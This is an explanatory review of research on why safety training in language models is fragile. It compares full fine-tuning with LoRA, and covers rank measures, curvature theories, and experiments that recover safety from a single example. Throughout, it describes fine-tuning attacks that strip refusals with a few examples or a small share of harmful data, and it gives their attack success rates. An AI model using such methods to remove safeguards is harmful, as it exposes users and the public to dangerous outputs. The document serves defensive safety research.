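# Robustness of safety trained with full fine-tuning and with LoRA adapters

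## Two ways to train safety into a model, and the question about rank

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. The model, a neural network that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, gets most of its knowledge from pre-training on a very large body of text. It learns little from that text about refusing a request for bomb-making instructions, so developers train it again on examples of the behavior they want. In full fine-tuning, this second training can change every weight in the network. With LoRA, developers leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. After either method, a little more training can remove the refusals, and researchers disagree about why. Some suspect that safety training may be easy to undo if it changes the weights along only a few directions, which is called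 a low-rank change. Others think the low rank and the fragility both result from what the model is trained to do.

### What safety training asks for

The plainest method is supervised fine-tuning on refusals. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the weights until the refusal becomes probable. For a request $x$ and a refusal $y$, training lowers the loss

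$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which adds up, over the tokens of the refusal, how improbable the model found each one after everything that came before it.

Preference optimization adds a text to avoid. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each request comes with a refusal $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

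Here $p_0$ is the model before training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the refusal gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the harmful answer does. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the gradients of both formulas break down into contributions from single tokens.

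Either formula can be used to train all of a model's weights or only a LoRA adapter. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a refusal set and a preference set from the same 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), then trained on each set with full fine-tuning and, separately, with LoRA.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

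Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix $W$ takes in a vector $x$ and puts out $Wx$. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of $W$, and the difference between the matrix after training and before it is the update, $\Delta W$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze $W$ and to build the update from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

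If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer chooses $r$, the LoRA rank, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can add the product into $W$ and discard the adapter.

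An adapter has far fewer parameters than the matrix it modifies. The number is $r$ times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while an adapter with $r = 8$ has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. The original motive for LoRA was efficiency, and safety played no part in it. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task requires a change of low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, whose matrices allow a rank of 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

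They also noted that raising $r$ to the full rank of the matrices roughly recovers full fine-tuning. In practice, other things change along with rank. Raising $r$ with $\alpha$ fixed shrinks the factor that multiplies $BA$, and developers often add adapters to only some of the matrices, whereas full fine-tuning changes them all. A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning that doesn't control for these differences therefore varies more than rank.

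### Singular values, rank and size

A matrix stretches some inputs more than others. The singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular input directions that the matrix sends to perpendicular outputs, and the singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along each direction. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The update size, or Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values.

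Two small updates show why rank and size need separate names:

$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2\\ 2 & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both have size $\sqrt{4+4+4+4} = 4$. $\Delta W_1$ turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), which is four times as long, and turns (1, −1) into (0, 0). Its singular values are 4 and 0, so its rank is 1 and an adapter with $r = 1$ can produce it. $\Delta W_2$ stretches both inputs by a factor of about 2.83. Its rank is 2, so no adapter with $r = 1$ can produce it. Tripling $\Delta W_1$ raises its size to 12 but leaves its rank at 1.

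In practice, hardly any singular value of an update is exactly zero after full fine-tuning, so nearly every update has full rank if rank is the number of nonzero singular values (Altaf, 2026, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*). Researchers therefore use less strict measures, which can disagree about the same matrix.

"Safety is low-rank" is also ambiguous in a second way, which matters more for the dispute. It may mean that a low-rank update is enough to produce refusals, or that safety training in fact makes a low-rank update. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found evidence for the first claim and against the second. In models trained for step-by-step reasoning, rank-1 adapters taught refusal about as well as full fine-tuning did, but full fine-tuning spread its change over many more directions. They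 tested the models directly after safety training, so the result doesn't show how long the refusals last.

### Shallow safety and the three senses of robustness

A model's safety is shallow when a small change to the prompt, the opening words of the reply or the weights removes it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) brought wide attention to this weakness. It showed that fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of a commercial model's refusals, and that even harmless data could weaken them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) traced much of the weakness to safety training having mainly changed the first few tokens of the reply.

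Their use of "shallow" is narrower than the one here, because it refers only to those opening tokens. It also has no necessary link with rank, which is a property of the weight update rather than of positions in the output. A rank-1 update can change every word of a reply, and a full-rank update can change only the first words.

The terms "robustness" and "forgetting" are also confusing because writers use them for three different losses. One is the loss of earlier abilities, such as mathematics, during safety training. Mou and colleagues study this loss, as do Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who use the common name "safety tax" for the loss of reasoning ability. In both studies, LoRA preserved earlier abilities better than full fine-tuning on refusals alone. These results do not establish that safety trained with LoRA will itself last.

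Safety may also erode during benign fine-tuning, when a customer trains the model on harmless data for their own task, or someone may try to remove it with a fine-tuning attack. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, put both on one scale, the share of harmful examples in the later training data, with benign fine-tuning at zero. A defence's success at one end of this scale is weak evidence that it will succeed at the other. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of SaLoRA, a defence that keeps later LoRA training away from directions important to safety. After benign fine-tuning, a small Llama model had a refusal rate of 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. (The baseline was 82%, so the benign data had done no damage for SaLoRA to prevent.) When harmful question-and-answer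 pairs made up 5% of the data, the attack success rate with SaLoRA was 84% on Llama and 88% on a Qwen model, compared with 94 to 96% without it.

### Installing safety and attacking it

A developer may use LoRA to train safety into a model, and an attacker may use it to remove that safety. The dispute about rank concerns the developer's use, but most of the literature varies the attack. Of the 23 attacks in the survey by Huang and colleagues, 14 use full fine-tuning alone, four use LoRA alone, one uses both, and the rest go through a company's fine-tuning service or use reinforcement learning. Twenty of the survey's 38 defences start with a model that has already had safety training, usually from the company that released it. The survey's tables record the method of the later fine-tuning but not the method used for the original safety training.

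| | Attack by full fine-tuning | Attack with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety installed by full fine-tuning** | Well filled. Example: the main Llama-2 experiments of Qi and colleagues in 2023 | Well filled. Example: the supplementary experiments in the same paper, with LoRA and similar methods |
| **Safety installed with LoRA** | Almost empty | Partly filled. Example: the experiments of Huang and colleagues |

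The upper row assumes that the makers of released chat models trained them in full, which is likely but seldom checked. In the lower row, Huang and colleagues took a Llama-2 model without safety training, installed refusals with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.001, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA at 0.00001. They chose the smaller rate for the second step partly because it would not raise harmfulness much by itself. Their results apply to that pair of settings and cannot establish whether full fine-tuning would have made the safety training more robust. Testing that requires running the same attack on models whose safety was installed each way, which means comparing the two rows within a column.

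### Cause or symptom

The cause reading is that safety is easy to remove because its update is low-rank or confined to a small part of the weights. Suppose a developer trains the same refusals into two copies of a model, one with a rank-1 adapter and the other with a rank-64 adapter, so that the updates are equal in size and the models refuse equally firmly. If the cause reading is right, the rank-64 model should still need more attack steps before it complies.

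Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) present the nearest published theory in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They argue that safe behaviour depends on a few directions in the space of all weights, along which even a small change sharply alters the model's answers, and that benign fine-tuning drifts into those directions even when it starts at right angles to them. The theory describes how sensitive the finished model is and does not cover the rank of the update that produced it. A full-rank update could also leave a model with few sensitive directions. The theory therefore supports the cause reading's claim about a small part of the weights, but does not test its claim about rank.

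Altaf's measurements weaken the half of the argument about rank. When the amount of training was held fixed, updates from instruction data had much the same shape as updates from Wikipedia text and, on one of his two models, as updates from computer code. If refusals are unusually fragile, a shape that other kinds of training also produce cannot fully explain why. However, his instruction data were general, and updates from training on refusals might have a different shape.

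The symptom reading attributes weak safety mainly to the objective and the data, which require only a small change in behaviour. Training makes only that small change, so the update is low-rank and the safety is weak. If this reading is right, the safety of the rank-1 and rank-64 models should fail after about the same number of steps, and different training examples should improve it even at rank 1.

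Lyu and colleagues supply a mechanism. Suppose the untrained model gives the opening "I" of a refusal a probability of 0.01, and gives each later word 0.9 once the refusal is under way. In the supervised loss, the gradient on the correct token's score has a magnitude of one minus the token's probability, which is 0.99 for the first token and 0.1 for each later one. Training therefore acts mainly on the opening. They prove more generally that late tokens contribute almost nothing if the starting model is nearly certain of them, and the proof does not depend on the rank of the update. But near certainty is a strong condition. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off, and they count values of about 0.5 as high. A token at 0.5 still gets half of the maximum gradient, so the real effect must be milder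 than the theorem's.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers another explanation that doesn't involve rank. It describes models as elastic, meaning that further training can move them back toward their pre-trained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates this as a pull toward the behaviour learned from a dataset. The pull grows with the dataset's size, and pre-training uses far more data than safety training.

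A third possibility is that rank matters only through something that tends to come with it. A higher-rank adapter may have a larger update or learn to refuse more firmly. If so, the rank-64 model's safety would outlast the rank-1 model's only when the comparison didn't match them on update size and firmness of refusal. Doubling the size of a rank-1 update, which doesn't change its rank, should also make the safety harder to remove.

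The evidence is mixed on whether more safety training makes a model's safety harder to undo. In *LoX* (2025), models trained on more safety examples, up to 65,600, lost less of their safety when later fine-tuned on school mathematics. But *Language Models Resist Alignment* reports that the more deeply a model is aligned, the faster it returns to its old behaviour under training meant to reverse the alignment. Both findings may be true, because the mathematics training was benign and the reversal training was closer to an attack.

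One result is fairly direct evidence against the simplest form of the cause reading. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), LoRA fine-tuning lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate for harmful requests from 99.8% to 82.7%. When the model's weights were given a rank-one safety edit before the same kind of fine-tuning, the rate afterwards was 98.6%. The edit gave lasting protection even though its rank was the lowest possible. But the model already had its developer's safety training, and the edit may have worked by strengthening the existing refusals, as the third possibility would predict.

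## Theory: what a low-rank update should do to safety

To settle the dispute, a theory would need to predict how many steps an attack takes to remove the safe behaviour after each kind of safety training. The available theories describe related things, such as what new training erases or how sharply safe behaviour reacts to a change in the weights. Predicting the number of steps from them takes some inference, which is often weaker than the theorem it starts from.

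### A linear model of learning and forgetting

Xue and Mirzasoleiman built the most explicit of these theories to explain why LoRA preserved reasoning ability during safety training. They replace the language model with a single matrix $W$ and ordinary linear regression. A task has a target matrix $\Theta$ and a set of input directions that carry its signal. Inputs have scale $s$ along the signal directions and scale $\sigma$ along all the others, which carry only noise. The average squared error is then

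$$L(W) = s^2\,\|P(W-\Theta)\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\|(I-P)W\|^2,$$

where $P$ keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the signal directions and $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm. The first term is the error on the signal. The second grows with any response to noise, and it causes all the forgetting in this model.

Training starts from weights that solve a base task perfectly and then fits a new task. Both tasks have the same overall scale, so that a model which always answers zero has loss $C$ on either. The theorems rest on three assumptions:

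- **A1.** The signal directions of the two tasks are at right angles to each other.
- **A2.** Each task has some noise, but far less than the other task has signal.
- **A3.** The largest singular value of the base task, divided by the smallest nonzero one of the new task, is below the new task's ratio of signal to noise. Only the guarantee for LoRA needs this condition, which makes it more worthwhile to fit the new task than to suppress noise.

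Under A1 and A2, full fine-tuning fits the new task perfectly and ends with a loss of at least $C$ on the base task. In the new task's data, the base task's directions contain only noise. Weights that respond to these directions slightly increase the new task's loss, so gradient descent eventually removes them.

LoRA has less freedom to do this. How much less depends on a quantity called stable rank, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman call intrinsic dimension. The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its largest squared singular value, and it is low when a few directions dominate. The small updates $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$ in the previous section have stable ranks of 16/16 = 1 and 16/8 = 2.

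A LoRA update of rank $r$ can fit the new task only if that task is low-dimensional:

$$L_{\text{new}} \ge C\left(1-\frac{r}{d_{\text{new}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{new}}$ is the new task's intrinsic dimension. If $d_{\text{new}}$ is 50, a rank-1 adapter keeps at least 98% of the loss that it would have by always answering zero.

When $r$ is large enough to represent the new task exactly, LoRA fits it almost perfectly, and any rank left over is the overshoot $\Delta = r - r_{\text{new}}$. The damage to the base task then obeys

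$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{d_{\text{base}}}$$

plus a term that vanishes as the noise does. Suppose a developer uses $r = 8$ for a safety task of rank 1, which gives an overshoot of 7. If the base ability has intrinsic dimension 118.5, its loss is at most 7/118.5, or about $0.06C$. With intrinsic dimension 15.5 the limit is about $0.45C$. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used these two dimensions in simulations. A wide range of ranks worked well for both tasks at 118.5, and only a narrow range did at 15.5.

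The proof also shows that the damage comes from the adapter deleting the largest singular directions of the starting weights, one for each unit of overshoot. Once the adapter has fitted the new task, these deletions reduce the remaining loss the most. A base ability spread over many directions loses little from each deletion.

The same algebra bears on the dispute in a way that Xue and Mirzasoleiman do not discuss. Suppose safety is the new task and has rank 1. A rank-1 adapter ends at $\Theta_{\text{base}} + \Theta_{\text{safe}}$, so its update is $\Theta_{\text{safe}}$. Full fine-tuning ends at $\Theta_{\text{safe}}$ alone, so its update is $\Theta_{\text{safe}} - \Theta_{\text{base}}$, whose rank may be in the hundreds. Yet both finished models contain the same safety matrix, and all the additional rank in the full update comes from deleting the base task. At least in this theoretical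 model, a high-rank safety update does not indicate a more elaborate form of safety.

### A second round, with safety as the base task

The theorems can also be applied to what happens to safety afterwards, by treating safety as the base task and the attack as the new task. This is again an inference, because the theorems were meant only for the first round.

If the attacker uses full fine-tuning, the loss on safety ends at $C$ or more, as bad as if the model had never learned any. If the attacker uses LoRA, a lower bound from the same paper applies:

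$$L_{\text{safe}} \ge C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\operatorname{rank}(\Theta_{\text{safe}})},$$

again up to a vanishing term. For safety of rank 1, one spare direction in the attacker's adapter is enough to raise the loss to $C$. An ability of rank 500 might lose as little as 0.2% from the same spare direction.

How the developer installed low-dimensional safety hardly matters here, as one would expect under the symptom reading. After full fine-tuning, the weights contain only the safety matrix, and the attack's first spare direction deletes it. After LoRA, the weights also contain the older abilities, but the attack deletes the largest singular directions first. If all tasks have the same signal scale, a one-directional safety task has a singular value about 10.9 times ($\sqrt{118.5}$) the largest singular value of an ability with intrinsic dimension 118.5. The attack therefore still deletes safety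 first, provided that safety and the ability also write to separate output directions.

It is unclear how far this carries over to real attacks, partly because nobody knows what rank a real attack needs. If the attacker's adapter has exactly that rank, there is no overshoot, and the theorem implies that safety survives.

Assumption A1, that the signal directions are separate, is more problematic. It is plausible for benign fine-tuning, where the customer's data and the harmful requests may have little in common. But a fine-tuning attack trains on the same requests as safety training, paired with opposite answers, so it overwrites the safety matrix directly and doesn't depend on the noise term. If the attack's target is $-\Theta_{\text{safe}}$, the required change has the same rank as the safety task, so a rank-1 adapter can make it. Without A1, the theory therefore predicts that harmful attacks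 are more effective, but that it still doesn't matter whether safety was trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA.

The length of training also matters, because the theorems describe training that has run to convergence. With a signal scale of 1, a noise scale of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.25, each step of full fine-tuning halves the error on the new task but shrinks the safety weights, which lie in the noise directions, by only 0.5%. After ten steps, the error in the new task's weights has fallen about a thousandfold, while the safety weights have shrunk by 5%. They take about 138 steps to shrink by half. Benign fine-tuning that stopped as soon as it had learned its own task would leave safety nearly intact, so the theorem cannot explain a collapse early in training. But an attack that trained on the same requests as the safety training would overwrite safety as quickly as the model learns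 a new task.

And of course a language model is not a linear regression. The theorems measure squared error, whereas a refusal either happens or doesn't.

### The cancellation argument

The cause reading can draw on a different piece of matrix algebra. An attacker who wants to undo a safety update $\Delta W$ could try to subtract it. By the Eckart–Young theorem, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman also use in their proofs, the closest rank-$k$ matrix to $\Delta W$ keeps its $k$ largest singular values and drops the rest. An attack adapter of rank $k$ can therefore cancel at most this share of the update's squared size:

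$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \;\le\; \frac{k}{\text{stable rank of }\Delta W}.$$

A rank-1 attack can cancel all of a rank-1 safety update, but at most 2% of an update with stable rank 50. A rank-8 attack can cancel at most 16% of that second update. If removing safety required cancelling the update, a developer could protect a model by spreading safety training over many directions.

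The protection would work only against attackers who use low-rank adapters, because full fine-tuning has no limit on $k$ and can subtract an update of any rank. The distance the weights would have to move depends on the size of the update, not its rank.

There is also a larger gap in the argument. An attacker has to change the model's behaviour, and that may not require cancelling much of anything. Take $\Delta W_2$ from the previous section as the whole safety update:

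$$\Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2\\ 2 & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose harmful requests arrive as the input (1, 0) and the model refuses whenever the first number in its output is positive. The output is (2, 2), so it refuses. The attacker now subtracts 3 from the top-left entry, which is a rank-1 change. The output becomes (−1, 2) and the model complies. The squared size of the update falls from 16 to 13. The attacker has removed all of the refusals by cancelling 19% of the update's squared size, well below the 50% that Eckart–Young allows.

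The argument would be stronger if refusals of different kinds of request depended on different directions, so that an attacker had to switch each one off separately. But the protection would then come from how the model computes its refusals, and full fine-tuning can make a high-rank update without producing this redundancy, as the linear model showed. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier findings that one direction in a model's internal activity, or a few, can control refusal. If that is typical, an attacker has to switch off only a few directions, whatever the rank of the update.

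### How sharply safety reacts to a change in the weights

If an attacker can leave most of the update in place, what matters is which small changes do the most damage. Curvature theories address this with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which records how strongly a model's output probabilities react to small changes in its weights. Write the change in all the weights as one long vector $\delta$. For small changes, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

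$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta.$$

Each eigenvalue of $F$ measures the sharpness along its eigenvector. For a step $\delta$ of length 0.1, the quadratic term $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$ is 0.5 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100 and 0.00005 along one with eigenvalue 0.01.

If only a few directions are sharp, benign fine-tuning ought to be harmless. A random direction in a model with 7 billion weights has, on average, about three billionths of its squared length in any given set of 20 directions. Springer and colleagues trace the drift into the sharp directions to the gradient $g$ of the later training, which turns as the weights move. After training time $t$ the weights have moved by

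$$\delta(t) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

If $g$ starts at right angles to the sharp directions, the first term doesn't move the weights along them, but the second may. Let $\gamma$ measure how much the second term moves the weights along these directions, weighted by their sharpness. The weighted movement then grows at least as fast as $\gamma t^2/2$. Because the damage depends on the square of this movement, the loss of safety is at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$ early in training. If the loss of safety follows this curve, doubling the training time multiplies it by 16, so safety would appear to change little at first and then drop suddenly.

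However, the proof assumes this push, and Springer and colleagues found that calculating $\gamma$ required too much computation. They instead tested a simpler score, the overlap between the final update from the later training and the sharp directions. The score separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones when the later training was full fine-tuning, but not when it was LoRA. They suspect that the cause is intruder dimensions, which are strong singular vectors of the tuned weights that resemble none of the original ones. Which method produced the higher harmfulness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, also depended on the dataset. On a small Llama model, 100 instruction examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data gave a rating of 3.70 with full fine-tuning and 1.18 with LoRA. Risky financial advice gave 3.82 with full fine-tuning and 4.71 with LoRA.

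Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report a different pattern in how curvature changes. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models further on refusals and estimated the Fisher matrix before and after. Safety training made the model flatter, reducing the largest eigenvalues for safety roughly 100-fold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in one matrix of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for safety, but only 1.2-fold in a comparison model trained on science questions. The attack success rate for the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals rose from zero to 59.6%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests after benign fine-tuning, but that the fine-tuning breaks the late step that turns recognition into refusal.

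Several parts of this evidence are weaker than they look. Guo and colleagues built each Fisher matrix from 100 examples, with one gradient per example, so its rank could not exceed 100. Their comparison with science questions is more informative because both matrices have the same limit. The top direction held 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science questions. But by another of their measures, the effective ranks were 8 for safety and 11 for science questions, not a large difference.

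The rise in sharpness may also be a result of the collapse. The gradients in this Fisher matrix come from the log-probability of a refusal, and Lyu and colleagues' calculation showed that such gradients shrink when the refusal is already likely. Good safety training should therefore reduce sharpness, and losing the refusals should increase it again. This wouldn't explain why the sharpening is concentrated in the last layers, so the point about location may still hold.

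To test where the damage lies, Guo and colleagues copied internal activity from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusal over compliance, but the model computes its next word directly from that state, so a figure near 100% is almost guaranteed. A simpler test is more persuasive. Starting the damaged model's reply with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights.

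Both studies compare LoRA with full fine-tuning only in the later training that attacks safety, not in the training that installs it. For Guo and colleagues' most heavily trained Llama model, 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate to 11.0% with LoRA and 59.6% with full fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 31.2% and 67.6%. The two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes. Installing safety with LoRA could produce different curvature than installing it with full fine-tuning, but curvature theory gives no reason to expect the difference to depend on rank.

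### One safe example

Removal has a mirror image in recovery. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, got by with one. They fine-tuned released chat models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then trained them for ten epochs on one request about bypassing security checks, paired with a refusal. On a Llama model the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 95.5% and then fell to zero. On a Mistral model it went from 23.6% to 98.5% and back down to 16.4%. (GPT-4.1 took ten examples, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts no fewer.)

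The choice of example mattered. On Llama-2, a refusal about malware left an attack success rate of 16.4%, while the best general refusals reduced it to 0%. An optimization procedure selected the example from 256 candidates. All the models had received safety training from their developers before the harmful fine-tuning, so the single example only had to restore refusal behavior they had already learned.

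Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the low rank of the safety gradient. In the four open models they measured, the 20 largest singular values accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared norm. The gradient from one example also pointed in much the same directions as the average over the full set of safety examples, which helps explain why training on one refusal can replace training on many. The low rank itself explains less. For any weight matrix, the gradient from one example is a sum of rank-1 terms, one for each token, so any short request and response will give a low-rank gradient.

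They also prove a result about speed, which makes it the nearest thing here to a theory of steps. Let $\ell$ be the greatest curvature of the recovery loss. The key assumption is that this curvature has low effective rank near the current weights, meaning that the sum of its eigenvalues is at most $r$ times the largest. (This $r$ describes the loss and is not a LoRA rank.) A further condition, with constant $\mu$, keeps the gradient from becoming small while the loss is still high. The number of steps needed to bring the excess loss down to $\varepsilon$ is then at most of the order of

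$$r\cdot\frac{\ell}{\mu}\cdot\log\frac{\text{initial excess loss}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of weights does not appear, which fits their finding that Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten epochs.

The theorem does not show that low rank makes recovery quick, though. The factor $r$ comes from requiring a step size of at most $1/(\ell r)$. The textbook analysis of gradient descent allows a step of $1/\ell$ under the same two constants, which removes $r$ from the bound. A loss with full-rank curvature would satisfy this faster bound too. If the new loss is the attacker's, the same mathematics applies to removing safety, so the speed of removal also depends on $\ell$, $\mu$ and the starting loss. The rank of the original safety update could affect that speed only by changing those quantities.

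Refusals are easy to remove and restore, which fits the symptom reading well because it suggests that both changes in behaviour are small. This does not rule out the cause reading, since a change confined to a few directions would also be easy to make and reverse.

### Explanations from data and objectives

*Language Models Resist Alignment* derives the fragility of safety from quantities of data. Its starting point is that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem, because a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. The theory treats a model of limited size as a compressor of three datasets at once: the pre-training text, the safety data and a small later dataset. When the later dataset grows, the model's compression of both older datasets shifts. The shift is faster for the safety data, by a factor of the order of

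$$k = \frac{\text{size of the pre-training data}}{\text{size of the safety data}}.$$

If there were a million times more pre-training text than safety data, the effect of the safety data would fade about a million times faster than the effect of the pre-training text. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

An adapter and a full update trained on the same refusals have the same $k$, so their safety should be equally weak. This is a pure symptom-type theory, but it simplifies a good deal. It assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns are very common and most are rare, and that the later dataset is much smaller than the safety data. It also treats the model as if it learned from all three datasets at once, although real safety training comes after pre-training and an attack comes after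 both. Because the theory leaves out this order, it doesn't represent training steps, and its prediction about how many steps it takes to remove safety is only qualitative.

Lyu and colleagues' proof about late tokens, which applies at the start of safety training, extends to LoRA more directly. Let $G$ be the gradient for a weight matrix $W$ in full fine-tuning. By the chain rule, an adapter receives

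$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}G.$$

Anything missing from $G$ is missing from both, so at the start of training an adapter of any rank learns from the same few opening tokens as full fine-tuning. The two methods could diverge later in training, which the proof does not cover.

### Predictions for steps to removal

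The predictions below are for two models that have equally large safety updates, refuse equally firmly, and face the same attack. Most are inferences from theories developed for other purposes.

| Theory | Safety installed with LoRA | Safety installed by full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Regression theorems (Xue and Mirzasoleiman), applied to a second round | Few steps if the attack uses the same requests, many if its data are unrelated | About the same, because the safety matrix is the same |
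| Cancellation argument | Few steps when the update has low rank | More steps against a low-rank attack if the update has high stable rank; no advantage against full fine-tuning |
| Curvature (Springer and colleagues; Guo and colleagues) | Depends on the sharpness of the finished model; no prediction from rank | Depends on the sharpness of the finished model; no prediction from rank |
| Convergence theorem (Zhang and colleagues), applied to an attack | Depends on the curvature of the attacker's loss | The same, unless installation changes that curvature |
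| Elasticity (*Language Models Resist Alignment*) | Few steps when safety data are scarce | The same for the same data |
| Early-token gradients (Lyu and colleagues) | Few steps when training teaches mainly the opening words | The same for the same objective and data, at least early in training |

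## Measurements of the weights: how many directions a safety update uses

The cancellation argument is the only one of these theories in which the rank of a safety update affects how long the safety lasts. Applying it requires the stable rank of real updates. Researchers have measured this and several other kinds of rank. Some describe fine-tuning updates as nearly full-rank and others describe them as highly concentrated, but both descriptions can be true of the same matrix.

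### Five measures of one update

Write $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ for the singular values of an update, and $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j \sigma_j^2$ for the share of its squared size along direction $i$. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1. The strong direction then holds half of the squared size, and the hundred weak ones share the other half. Five common measures give very different answers for this update:

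| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest | 101 |
| Entropy effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i)$, with $q_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$ | 89 |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest directions that together hold 90% of the squared size | 81 |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 4.0 |
| Stable rank | $1/p_1$ | 2 |

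The threshold count gives equal weight to every direction above the threshold, whereas stable rank depends only on the strongest direction's share of the update. The threshold is also arbitrary, and raising it from 1% to 11% of the largest singular value would reduce the count here from 101 to 1.

Both 101 and 2 are correct. A rank-1 adapter could reproduce half of this update's squared size, but reproducing 90% would take rank 81. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports that for real updates from full fine-tuning, the rank needed to reach 90% is 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter.

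### Comparing updates with noise

A random matrix also has stronger and weaker directions, so a rank number means little without the value for noise. If the entries of an $m$ by $n$ matrix are independent random numbers with the same variance, its stable rank is close to

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}.$$

A square matrix of random numbers has a stable rank of about a quarter of its full rank, which is 224 for an 896 by 896 matrix.

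Altaf used this comparison to re-examine full fine-tuning. He trained two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on 10,000 instruction examples for three epochs, changing all the weights except the embeddings. He then measured the update to every attention and MLP matrix. He used the difference between two random initializations of the same model as noise.

By the threshold count, the Qwen update used 97% of the directions available to it, compared with 99.6% for noise, so on this measure it looked almost random. Its stable rank was 9.7% of the maximum, about 4.5 times lower than the 43.6% for noise. The entropy effective rank and the 90% energy rank, which earlier studies had used, were 12% and 25% below noise, differences between those of the other two measures. The strongest direction made up 4.2% of the update's squared size, compared with 0.6% for noise. The update therefore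 had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the tail made up most of the squared size. On SmolLM2, the update's stable rank was about 14 times lower than that of noise.

Rounding can spoil such measurements. Altaf first stored the weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and between 77% and 98% of them never changed because each training step was too small to register. His results largely reflected rounding, so he repeated the runs with 32-bit weights and checked that nearly all the weights had changed.

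### Controls without alignment content

To test whether the update is concentrated because instruction training teaches something small and specific, Altaf trained the same models on similar amounts of Wikipedia text and Python code. On Qwen, the stable ranks were 9.7% of the maximum for instructions, 9.3% for Wikipedia and 9.4% for code. The data made more difference on SmolLM2, but the value for instructions (2.5%) was still between those for Wikipedia (2.0%) and code (3.4%).

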